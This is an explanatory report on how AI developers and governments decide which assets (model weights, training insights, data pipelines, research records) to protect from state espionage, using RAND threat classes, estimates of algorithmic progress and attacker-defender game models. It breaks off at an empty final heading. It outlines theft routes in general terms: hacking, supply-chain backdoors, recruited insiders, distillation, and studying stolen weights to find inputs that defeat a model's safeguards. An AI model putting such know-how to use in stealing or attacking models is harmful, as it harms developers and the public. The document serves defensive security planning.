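# Narrow and Broad Lists for Protecting AI Assets from State Espionage

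## What is being protected, from whom, and what a protection list does

Protection lists are written statements of which technologies or assets get special protection. Governments write them as laws and policy documents, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) keep them as internal registers. A narrow list names a few specific assets, usually with a measurable test for what counts, while a broad list names whole fields of technology or many kinds of asset, usually without such a test. Strong security costs money and slows research, so nobody can apply it to everything, and whoever writes a list has to decide how much to leave off. That decision needs more care when the worry is espionage by foreign states, because those states can often read the list.

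### The assets in a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model that matches or beats the most capable ones of its day. Building one takes data, computing power and know-how, and each stage produces something a rival could use.

Building a model starts with data. Developers scrape text, code and images from the public internet, buy more from commercial sellers, remove duplicates and low-quality material, generate artificial examples where real ones are scarce, and decide the order in which to use it all in training. The methods and software for doing this make up the data pipeline. The research institute RAND (2024) pointed out in *Securing AI Model Weights* that much of the raw material is public or for sale, so developers have little exclusive control over it. They have more exclusive control over their pipelines, and two companies that start with the same web pages can end up with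 very different training sets.

Researchers also choose an architecture (the structure of the model before it has learned anything) and a way of training it. Engineers turn those choices into source code, which can run to tens of thousands of lines. The code draws on algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), sorts these insights by when they apply. Some improve a model before or during its main training. Examples include the transformer, which is the architecture behind most language models, and better ways of cleaning data at scale. Others work on a model that already exists. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, uses people's judgements of a model's answers to make it more useful. The rest make a finished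 model cheaper to run or get better answers out of it.

The training run is next. Thousands of specialised chips process the data and adjust the numbers inside the model, called weights, until its predictions improve. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The system periodically saves a copy of them, called a checkpoint, so that a crash does not wipe out the work. A long run can leave many checkpoints in storage, and the late ones are close to the finished product. Further training then turns the raw model into a usable assistant. The final weights are a file, which takes up terabytes for the largest models.

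RAND cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both old models by now. Running such a model on a thousand tokens, or about 750 words, cost less than half a cent. A thief who gets the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. If the developer has already published the weights for anyone to download, as with an open-weight model, there is no reason to guard that file against theft.

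The training run also depends on the designs of the computing systems: the chips, the network that lets thousands of them work as one machine, and the software that divides the job among them.

These categories overlap, which makes a list harder to draft. A training recipe can exist in code, in an internal document and in its inventors' memories, and each form is open to a different kind of theft. A list that names only "source code" misses the last two. The weights can also reveal part of the architecture. Data and know-how can be part of the same pipeline, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count a new data-cleaning method as an algorithmic insight but not the dataset it produces.

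### Who steals, and by what routes

The 2024 RAND study sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC), according to the people, time, money and existing infrastructure behind a single operation. The 2026 study used the same scale.

| Class | People and time | Budget, up to | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, for several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
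| OC2 | One broadly capable professional, for several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or one insider with good access | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, for a year, with state resources | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
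| OC5 | 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, for years, with state resources | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

State espionage mostly falls in the last two rows, but the budgets probably overstate the financial obstacle for a state. As RAND noted, an intelligence service reuses tools and infrastructure it has already paid for, so one more operation costs it far less than the full budget.

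The gap between OC4 and OC5 affects how long a list should be. By RAND's definitions, the leading cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. The first figure is plausible, since RAND cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. A service that can make a hundred attempts can try for both a company's weights and its data pipeline. Operations are scarce enough to force a choice only at OC5, where one might take years and a thousand people.

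RAND counted 38 techniques for stealing weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues counted 44 for stealing insights. These fall into a few broad groups. Hackers exploit software flaws, stolen passwords and badly configured systems, or find a spare copy of a sensitive file on an unsecured machine. Some attackers break in physically or listen in from outside. A rival can also train its own model on the answers of the company's model without breaking into its systems, which engineers call distillation.

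Attackers can also reach a target through its suppliers. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, a co-author of both RAND studies, describes the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019. Hackers whom investigators linked to Russian foreign intelligence planted a backdoor in one company's software updates. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the hackers picked out more than 200 of them as worth exploiting. AI developers are vulnerable to the same kind of attack because they rely heavily on shared open-source software.

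Insiders are harder still to deal with. A foreign service can bribe, blackmail or seduce an employee, or have its own agent apply for a job. Nevo gave the example of a company where fifty employees can read the weights in full and the chief executive is 98 per cent sure of each one. The chance that all fifty stay honest is 0.98 to the power of 50, about 36 per cent, so a leak is more likely than not. The calculation assumes that a 2 per cent doubt about someone means a 2 per cent chance of theft, and that each person acts independently. Both assumptions are debatable, but the example explains why security staff care so much about how many people can open a file.

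Insights can also leak through conversation. Terabytes of weights can't be passed on this way, but an insight may fit into a few sentences. Participants in the workshop behind the 2026 study thought the central idea of the transformer could have leaked through an overheard phone call. They ranked human intelligence, in which they included employees who talk too freely at conferences and parties, as the most serious threat to insights. This ranking is the judgement of about twenty experts, not a count of incidents, but it is consistent with how insights differ from weights. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but it can't do that with an idea its engineers use every day, even if it adds the idea to a protection list.

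### What a list can do

Some lists only set priorities. The White House published the latest version of its critical and emerging technologies (CET) list in August 2026, in the *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026). The list names 14 fields, from directed energy to space, and divides AI and autonomy into 12 subfields, including "foundation models". The strategy directs federal agencies to maintain American leadership in these fields through their research and development, and describes the subfields as illustrative and "not meant to be comprehensive". The list alone does not require companies to protect anything. It does not name model weights or data pipelines, and its closest reference to training methods is "techniques to enable next-generation AI systems".

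Other lists create legal duties, usually through export controls, which require a government licence before listed goods, software or know-how go to foreign countries or persons. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed forty additions to its catalogue of controlled technologies, 23 of them in AI. The proposal contained 14 bans and 26 licence requirements, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Exporters had to start registering transfers at once, before the ministry had settled the final list.

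The United States, by contrast, has dropped its export control on model weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally removed the control on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

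Export controls can help protect an asset from spies, even though spies ignore them and the duty to comply falls on the owner. An employee who passes the asset abroad may be breaking export law as well as a contract, and an owner cannot comply without knowing where the copies are. Regulators can also attach security conditions. The January 2025 rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), did so for data centres seeking approved status to receive advanced chips. It required them to keep covered weights on dedicated devices, to limit how fast data could leave through any interface that reached the weights, and to vet staff.

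Finally, a company can keep its own register of what it most wants to protect and decide who may see each item and under what safeguards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave the choice of items to the company and accept that it may protect some more than others. On their five-level scale of security, a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and settle for level 2 for its insights. A register can be far more exact than any public list because it can name a single unpublished technique, which a law could not do without revealing that the technique exists.

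### Three ways to be narrow

A list can be short in different respects, one of which is the number of fields it covers. AI is one of 14 fields on the White House list, whereas the American export entry for model weights concerned AI alone. Counting fields can be misleading, however. The August 2026 revision cut the White House list from 18 categories to 14, but CADE's *White House revises US critical technology priorities for national security* reports that the revision also added technologies such as post-quantum cryptography and hardened operating systems.

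A list can also be narrow in the kinds of asset it covers within a field. The export entry in the January 2025 rule covered only weights, but the rule's security conditions for data centres extended to "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training".

Finally, the lists differ in their threshold, meaning how large or capable something must be before the list applies. The American entry covered only unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. An operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on a computer. The White House list includes "foundation models" with no threshold, so on its face it covers modest models as well as frontier ones.

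A list can be narrow in one of these respects and broad in another, as China's draft is. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the draft covers weights, source code, chip designs and computing clusters, which is a wide range of assets. But a model trained on what Beijing calls "important data" is covered only if it has at least 2 trillion parameters (roughly, the number of weights) or ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage, and few models meet that test.

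A list that covers only weights leaves training methods unprotected, while a list that covers only models above a high threshold leaves out those just below it.

### Concentration or displacement

Does a short list concentrate protection where it counts, or does it send the spy to whatever its authors left off?

There are practical reasons to keep the list narrow. RAND chose to study weights partly because they are easier to secure than other assets, since the files are large and few people need to read them in full. Protection against state-level attackers also requires demanding measures, including isolated facilities, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Each item added to the list puts more staff under those restrictions.

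The worry about displacement comes from the same institute, where Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that companies "might not be able to rely on protecting just a few crown jewels", because some of the most valuable insights are also the easiest to carry away. This is consistent with the earlier study, which said that code, data and architecture mattered too but left them out of its scope. The warning is based on how easily insights can be taken, not on evidence that spies have switched targets.

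How well a narrow list works depends on how good a substitute an unlisted asset is for a listed one. A stolen training recipe is worth little to a thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to use it, so the defender benefits if a spy spends a year stealing one. But to a state that has all three, the recipe may be worth as much as the model weights, or more, and a list that covers only the weights then leaves out something the spy wanted anyway.

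## Listing the assets and ranking them by what a theft would give a rival state

The work starts with an inventory of everything worth stealing, which is then ranked. Without the inventory, nobody can judge what a short list leaves out. Two research organisations have published inventories that a drafter could start from, but both have gaps.

### Two inventories and what they miss

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues made an inventory of know-how. Their three groups of algorithmic insights follow the stages of a model's life: pretraining, the long main training run; post-training, the later work on the raw model; and inference, the running of the finished model. The inference group also includes quantization, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model needs fewer chips, and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. The inventory excludes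 weights, raw datasets and computing power, as well as public knowledge, unless a company has built that knowledge into a private implementation.

Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, started from data instead and listed seven components: training data; testing data, used to measure a trained model; models; model architectures; model weights; application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other software send questions to a model and receive answers; and software development kits (SDKs), packages of ready-made code for connecting an app to a model. The seven overlap, since Sherman defines a model as an architecture together with its weights. Sherman included APIs and SDKs because so much data passes through them, not because they are secret. Companies give SDKs to anyone who wants to build an app, so a spy gains nothing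 by stealing one. They belong on a list of things to defend against tampering, but a ranking by theft value can leave them out.

Sherman openly leaves out skilled people, computing hardware and AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). A less obvious omission is the activities that produce data, such as processing a dataset. Sherman chose to list the data itself instead, whereas the RAND inventory lists these activities but not the data. A company using only one of these inventories would protect the dataset or the method behind it, but not both.

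Neither inventory includes research records, meaning experimental results and internal measurements of progress. From August to October 2026, the evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". RAND's definition of an insight could be read broadly enough to cover such records, but none of its three categories mentions them.

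Records are worth stealing because most research effort goes into ideas that fail, and a rival who can read the results can skip those ideas. A public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model called NanoGPT as quickly as possible gives a rough idea of the cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements have made the training 33 times faster since May 2024. METR (2026) put the human labour behind each further 1 per cent at very roughly $2,500. Two of the most active contributors told METR that most of the time had gone into ideas that didn't work. A 33-fold gain amounts to about 350 steps of 1 per cent, so at METR's rate the whole improvement would have cost a little under $900,000. This estimate is for a toy model, and it is too high if the early gains came more easily. Anyone can now get all of these improvements for free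 by reading the contest's public log.

Companies don't agree on how sensitive these records are. In November 2026 OpenAI published the history of its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a raw model predicts text it has not seen. Its chief scientist conceded in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Anthropic's chief science officer responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), and remarked that labs rarely share this kind of data.

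Both inventories also leave out the designs of chips and computing clusters. Toner (2026), in written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, named four kinds of intellectual property at risk: AI models, algorithmic secrets, training datasets and AI hardware. This list is the shortest of these and the closest to complete because it names whole categories, but it doesn't help an engineer decide which techniques count as secrets.

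### Six traits for comparing assets

A drafter needs a common way to describe such different assets before ranking them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use six traits. Size, access, medium and observability affect how hard an insight is to protect, while transferability and shelf life affect how much a thief would want it. RAND devised the traits for insights, but they also work for a weights file. The table applies them to typical cases.

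| Trait | Weights file | Short training trick | Large data pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size: how much there is to copy | Terabytes for the largest models | A few sentences | Tens of thousands of lines of code, plus settings |
| Access: who needs it for their work | Few people need to read it in full | Everyone who sets up training runs | Data engineers, researchers, sometimes contractors |
| Medium: where it exists | A file on known servers | Code, slides, messages and memories | Code, documents and staff experience |
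| Observability: what outsiders can infer | They see the model's answers, not the file | Usually nothing | Something, from what the model knows and how it writes |
| Transferability: whether it works elsewhere | Runs on any large enough set of suitable chips, but remains one model | High, if it works at other scales | Mixed: filtering rules carry over, links to in-house systems don't |
| Shelf life: how long it gives an advantage | Until equally good models are cheap or free | Weeks to years, until someone publishes or rediscovers it | Often long, but only with upkeep |

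The training trick is the hardest of the three to guard. It may also be the most valuable, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend.

A spy doesn't need to steal the whole pipeline, so its bulk protects it less than it seems to. Someone who learns only the rules for deciding which web pages to keep may get much of the benefit, and those rules might fit on one page. Splitting a pipeline into several entries therefore makes more sense than giving it one rank.

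An item can come off the list the day a product ships if using the product reveals it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Anyone who used one could see that the idea worked, so guarding the idea no longer served a purpose. The training method was harder to see from outside, so a company could still usefully protect it.

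### A working model, or the means to build the next one

The case for putting weights first begins with RAND's 2024 reasoning that one file holds the result of everything expensive that went into a model, including the computing, the data and the algorithmic work. A RAND mailing about the study said the weights represent everything the model has learned. A thief needs no research to run the file at once, or to train the model further for purposes its makers would have refused.

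Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept all of this, but they argue that some insights are "more strategically valuable than any single model" because a thief can apply them to one model after another. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. If someone had stolen the technique before researchers published it, every large language model the thief trained afterwards would have been easier to use and steer, and the advantage would have compounded.

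The Chinese company DeepSeek illustrates how much a thief would need to use an insight. Its V3 and R1 models were competitive with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the computing power, partly thanks to better algorithms. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million of computing for V3's final training run, excluding earlier research and experiments, but analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Good methods made up for a shortage of chips, but only at a company that already had many chips and capable engineers. A thief without these could still sell the insight to a state that has them.

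Stolen weights go out of date, because one theft yields one model and its developer will soon have a better one. This matters less if the spy keeps access to the company's systems and can come back for the next model. The strength of each side's case depends on how quickly AI methods improve.

### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing a model needs to reach the same ability. A technique that halves the requirement has a compute efficiency gain of two. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that researchers multiply this gain by the computing used in training to get "effective compute". A lab with 10,000 chips and methods twice as efficient has the same effective compute as one with 20,000 chips and the old methods.

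Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely on the best-known historical estimate, which is that the computing a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, efficiency rose by a factor of 2^(12/8), or 2.8, each year, which most people round to three. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates the rate with a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 and would have needed about 1,000 two years later.

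Newer estimates range from the same figure to twenty times that, largely because they measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) studied the price of running models and estimated a gain of about threefold a year for open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this result with the older estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that training efficiency rises four- to eightfold a year, depending on the method and the baseline, with error ranges as wide as one to ten.

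MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figure, 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. It measures catch-up, meaning how much less computing a follower needs to match what someone else has already done, and it includes post-training. The estimate probably overstates progress in algorithms alone, since a follower can also save computing by training on the leader's outputs. In the forum discussion of the piece, a commenter accepted a 16- to 26-fold yearly fall in the cost of reaching a benchmark score, but thought it overstated catch-up progress in the algorithms.

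The catch-up rate is still useful for ranking assets because it indicates how fast stolen weights lose their value as followers become able to match them without breaking in. Suppose a model took $100 million of computing to train. A year later, the same ability would cost about $33 million at a threefold rate, $6 million at 16-fold and less than $2 million at 60-fold.

The threefold yearly improvement in algorithms gives a rough value for stolen insights. The computing used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so effective compute grows about 15-fold. Suppose a rival is a year behind in both chips and methods, and it steals the leader's whole year of insights but gets no more chips. It gains a factor of three out of 15. Because these gains multiply, we compare their logarithms, and log 3 is about 40 per cent of log 15, so the theft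 closes about five months of the twelve-month gap. If algorithms improve eightfold a year, it closes nearly seven. Stolen weights close the full twelve months at once, but only for that one model, and the gap starts to open again when the leader releases the next.

This calculation assumes that an insight works as well for the thief as for the owner, which may not be true. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most past gains came from a few changes. At 2023 levels of computing, the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer accounted for 72 per cent of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The gains also depended on scale. An earlier study had estimated ten years of algorithmic progress at 22,000-fold, but for a small training run of 10^16 FLOP it could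 have been as little as twentyfold.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical technique that doubles efficiency at 10^15 FLOP and increases it a thousandfold at 10^25 FLOP. A state with large data centres would gain enormously from stealing the few sentences that describe the technique, while a thief with a few hundred chips would gain little.

If a few insights account for most of the progress, a company could in principle protect just those and share the rest. But it would have to recognise them early, which Google may not have done when it published the transformer openly in 2017. Early recognition is hard because a technique that works only at scale looks unimpressive until someone has paid to test it at several sizes.

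### What changed in 2026

Progress has since sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates from OpenAI's published figures that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, similarly suggests that two years of accumulated research came to fruition together at a company with spare computing power. If that is right, OpenAI spent 2024 and 2025 building up insights that its released models did not yet show. A spy who copied those insights then would have been well ahead of anyone studying the released models.

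Loss also doesn't account for post-training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports figures from Kaplan's post for three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, whose losses were almost identical, at 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902. On Anthropic's version of a general capability index, they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a better loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A register from those years that covered only pretraining methods would have left out most of what a rival wanted to know.

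Findings at Anthropic complicate the contrast between weights and insights. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the company's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR was confident that faster growth in computing was not the reason. METR attributed around 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it called that number very uncertain. If a model helps its makers invent the next one, a rival state that steals its weights gets some of that help too. But Anthropic's researchers mostly use their models as assistants, so the rival would still need researchers of its own.

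### The forecasters who put secrets first

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the essay *Situational Awareness* that protecting algorithmic secrets was arguably even more important at the time than protecting weights, because labs were already working out the methods behind the systems of the next few years, whereas the weights most worth stealing, those of a model that could do AI research by itself, did not exist yet. Aschenbrenner thought the secrets would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger, and expected key breakthroughs to leak there within 12 to 24 months.

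The valuation has held up fairly well. If gains are threefold each year, two years of secrets are worth a factor of nine, and most newer estimates imply a larger factor. The period covered by the prediction of a leak ended in June 2026. It is hard to tell whether the prediction came true, because copying an idea leaves no missing file and a rival with the same technique may have found it independently.

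*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, came with a security forecast by Romeo Dean. Dean rated the protection of weights and of algorithmic secrets separately, treating the secrets as an asset in their own right. In the scenario, Chinese spies gather secrets through constant low-level operations and save one large operation for the weights, which they steal in early 2027, a date still in the future. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi judged that METR's findings at Anthropic put the pace of research several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Dean's separate ratings have also held up, since RAND's 2026 study gives insights their own security scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite Dean's forecast as an attempt to quantify the effects of theft, but they decline to estimate the damage from any particular theft.

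The ranking depends on which state is the thief. For a state without large data centres or experienced AI engineers, model weights are by far the most useful thing to steal. China has the engineers and the data but fewer advanced chips than the United States, so methods that save computing power are especially useful to it. A defender against China has good reason to rank the best unpublished training methods equal to the newest model's weights and above the weights of older models.

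### What free models do to the ranking

Open-weight models push older closed models further down the ranking, because a stolen model is worth only what it can do beyond the best model anyone can download. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 with open weights around the start of 2025. After that, a foreign intelligence service had little reason to risk an operation to steal the original GPT-4, which was less than two years old, regardless of what it had cost to train.

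Old weights keep some value for purposes other than gaining capability. If the model is still in service, an attacker with the file can study it to find inputs that defeat its safeguards. An attacker may also be able to extract some private records from a model trained on them. But for ranking models by their value to a state that wants capability, a model's lead over open models is a much better guide than its training cost.

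Post-training insights, by contrast, become more valuable to a thief as free models improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that these techniques are relatively cheap to apply, so even a small team could use them to improve a public base model. A thief who learns how a leading company turns a raw model into a strong reasoner can try the method on a downloaded one, without stealing weights or paying for pretraining.

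### Attention that swings from one asset to the next

Rankings also change for worse reasons, such as fashion. Sherman recalls that around 2017 and 2018, much of Washington believed that "data is the new oil" and that the country with the most training data would lead in AI. By 2025 the same circles talked far less about training data and much more about model weights. Sherman warns that focusing on one component at a time produces policy that protects that component and leaves others exposed.

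Focusing on one asset can do harm that lasts after attention moves to another. When the quantity of data seemed decisive, many policy papers and industry lobbyists argued for weak privacy laws so that American companies could collect as much data as Chinese ones. Sherman points out that basic rules on data privacy and security help protect model weights from theft, so the earlier focus on data quantity worked against the later focus on securing weights.

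Sherman's evidence comes from policy debate and does not show that any spy exploited a shift in priorities. Some of the shifts were also justified. Weights became a valuable target only once companies were spending tens of millions of dollars to train a single general-purpose model, so a 2017 list that ranked them first would have been wrong at the time. But it is a mistake to drop an asset from the list because it has fallen in the ranking. Carefully chosen private datasets, for instance, are still valuable in drug discovery, even if they have become less important for chatbots.

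The emphasis may be shifting again. In testimony on distillation in April 2026, Toner cautioned senators that it was neither the only threat to American AI companies nor the only reason Chinese companies keep up. Chinese engineers are "genuinely innovative", Toner wrote, and anyone who wants the models, secrets, datasets or hardware can still use hacking or insiders.

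## Deciding how many assets to protect

After ranking the assets, the owner still has to decide how many to protect. Each asset added to the list takes effort away from those already on it, and a thief who can see how the owner has divided that effort will target whichever asset is now most worth stealing. American researchers worked on this problem after the attacks of September 2001, when the government had to choose which cities, ports and buildings to defend. Their models suit espionage fairly well, because a spy can also study the defences before choosing a target.

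### A thief who moves second

In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) modelled a defender who divides resources among several locations and an attacker who picks one to attack. Bier (2005), an earlier report of the same title on the same research, explains the model in plain words. The attacker sees the defences and picks the target with the highest v × p, where v is the target's value to the attacker and p is the chance that an attack on it succeeds. Spending more on a target lowers its p, with diminishing returns, but never to zero. The defender has only a rough idea of v, and may lose more or less from an attack than the attacker gains.

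In this model, leaving some assets unprotected is often best, especially when the budget is tight and the assets differ widely in value. An asset can also be "too secure" if protecting it pushes a spy toward another asset whose theft would do more harm. Suppose a spy values a company's model weights at 100 and its training methods at 80, while the company would lose 60 from the theft of the weights and 120 from the theft of the methods. If the company protects neither, the spy takes the weights and the company loses 60. If it makes the weights almost impossible to steal and does nothing else, the spy takes the methods and the company loses 120.

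Defending a large number of similar assets one by one is not worthwhile. Suppose a spy will steal one of a company's 500 training techniques, which all look equally valuable, and the theft would cost the company $10 million. Perfect protection for any one technique would save at most $20,000 on average, and less if the spy takes another instead. Bier concludes that spending on individual targets makes sense only if a few stand out as likely to be attacked.

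The defender must also decide how to divide the effort among those few assets. Mathematicians have studied a related problem, now called the Colonel Blotto game, since 1921. Two sides divide their forces among several battlefields at the same time, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. Paarporn and Marden (2026) explain in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* that an opponent can exploit any predictable division, so it is usually best to choose the division at random. The problem is much simpler when the attacker moves second. Powell (2009) proved in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* that the defender then always has one best plan, which is to make the attacker's best option as poor as possible. In symbols, the defender chooses the efforts that minimise the largest v × p. The defender spends on the most valuable asset until it is no more attractive to the attacker than the second,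 then on both until they are no more attractive than the third, and so on until the money runs out.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a company has four assets, worth 100, 80, 30 and 20 to a thief. If the company puts e units of effort into protecting an asset, the chance of theft is exp(−0.5e), so each extra unit cuts the chance by about 39 per cent. The company has 8 units in total, and each asset on its protection list takes 0.5 units of administration before any protection begins. The thief is certain to steal any asset left off the list.

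With one asset listed, the company has 7.5 units left and spends them all on the first asset. The thief could expect only 100 × exp(−3.75), or 2.4, from attacking it, so it takes the asset worth 80 instead.

If the company lists two assets, it has 7 units of effort left to protect them. The best split makes both equally attractive to the thief. Reducing an asset's attractiveness from v to V takes 2 ln(v/V) units of effort, so 2 ln(100/V) + 2 ln(80/V) = 7, which gives V of about 15.5. The thief therefore takes the unlisted asset worth 30.

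With three assets listed, the same steps with 6.5 units give a V of about 21, and the three assets get 3.1, 2.7 and 0.7 units. The unlisted fourth asset is worth 20, just under V, so the thief's best option is now worth about 21.

With four assets listed, 6 units remain. Levelling all four would put V at about 22, which is more than the fourth asset is worth even unprotected, so the company does better to spend nothing on protecting it, despite having spent half a unit to list it. The other three share the 6 units, and V comes to about 23.

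| Assets listed | Effort left | Best single theft | Expected total if the thief tries all four | Chance that all four thefts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 80 | 132 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 7.0 | 30 | 81 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 21 | 83 | 3.9% |
| 4 | 6.0 | 23 | 89 | 5.0% |

If the thief gets one theft and the company has a budget of 8 units, the company should list three assets. With 4 units it should list two, which limits the best theft to a value of 42, and with 12 units it should list all four, which limits it to 13. If there were no administrative charge for listing, the company should list all four even with 8 units, and the best theft would be worth about 17.

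The fourth column covers a thief who can attempt to steal every asset and keep whatever it gets, as a state that runs a hundred operations a year might. Protecting two assets is then slightly better than protecting three. This thief will try for the small assets anyway and can't be diverted to them, so the company gains most by concentrating its protection on the large ones.

The gaps between assets' values matter more than the number of assets protected. *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (Bier and Gutfraind, 2019) uses estimates of expected property losses from terrorism in ten American urban areas, which total $719 million, including $413 million for New York. If the government guards nothing, the attacker hits New York and 43 per cent of the total value survives. If it guards only New York, the attacker hits Chicago instead and 84 per cent survives. The paper also uses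 an invented set of ten targets with values from 413 to 719, in which the second most valuable is worth 712. Guarding only the most valuable of these raises the surviving share by about a tenth of a percentage point. A list that stops between two assets of nearly equal value, as a list of one does in this example, achieves very little.

### If the thief needs everything

So far any one asset has been useful to the thief without the others, which makes the assets substitutes. Now suppose they are complements, so that the thief needs all four to gain anything.

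If the four attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of a complete theft is the product of the four separate chances. With this formula for theft, that product depends only on the total effort, so it is exp(−0.5 × 7.5), or 2.4 per cent, with one asset listed and exp(−0.5 × 6), or 5.0 per cent, with four. Each extra entry raises the chance of a complete theft because it uses up half a unit of effort, and blocking the theft of one asset is already enough to prevent a complete theft. The company should list only one asset, and it can choose whichever is easiest to guard, even if that isn't the most valuable.

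Paarporn and Marden give a formula for a starker version, in which both sides commit their resources without seeing the other's plan and the thief needs to break through at only one of n points. If the defender has resources X and the thief has Y, the defender holds out with probability X/(2nY) when X is less than nY, and 1 − nY/(2X) otherwise. A defender with twice the thief's resources holds out 75 per cent of the time with one point to guard, but 25 per cent with four. It would need eight times the thief's resources to hold out 75 per cent of the time with four points. If the thief instead has to break through at all four points against a defender with twice its resources, the same formula with the roles swapped gives the thief a chance of only about 6 per cent.

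The right length for a list therefore depends on whether the assets are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, the list should continue down the ranking until the next asset is worth no more to the thief than the protected ones still are. If they are complements, protecting one of them well can be enough.

### Which of these describes AI

How useful a stolen AI asset is depends on what the thief already has. Anyone with the chips to run stolen weights can use them, but using a stolen training method also takes data, engineers and far more computing power.

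For a state without those resources, methods and chips are complements, so controlling chip exports also protects the methods. China already has those resources and can use either the weights or the methods, so an American company should treat its newest weights and its best unpublished methods as substitutes. If it lists only one of them, it makes the same mistake as the company that guarded the asset worth 100 and left the one worth 80 unguarded.

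Parts of a single training recipe are closer to complements. The rules for filtering data, the order in which the model sees it and the settings of the training run work together, so a thief with only one part can't reproduce the result. This favors guarding a few parts of the pipeline very well over guarding all of it moderately. The argument is weaker against a strong rival, whose experienced engineers can often work out a missing part themselves.

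Copies of the same asset, on the other hand, are perfect substitutes. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so a list with a single entry may cover dozens of places to defend. By Paarporn and Marden's formula, cutting the number of copies from ten to five helps a company as much as doubling its security budget, though neither changes the length of the list.

The model therefore supports protecting several assets against a capable state, but not the hundreds of minor techniques ranked below them. Those techniques are substitutes for one another, and protecting them individually is the hopeless case that Bier describes.

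### What breadth costs

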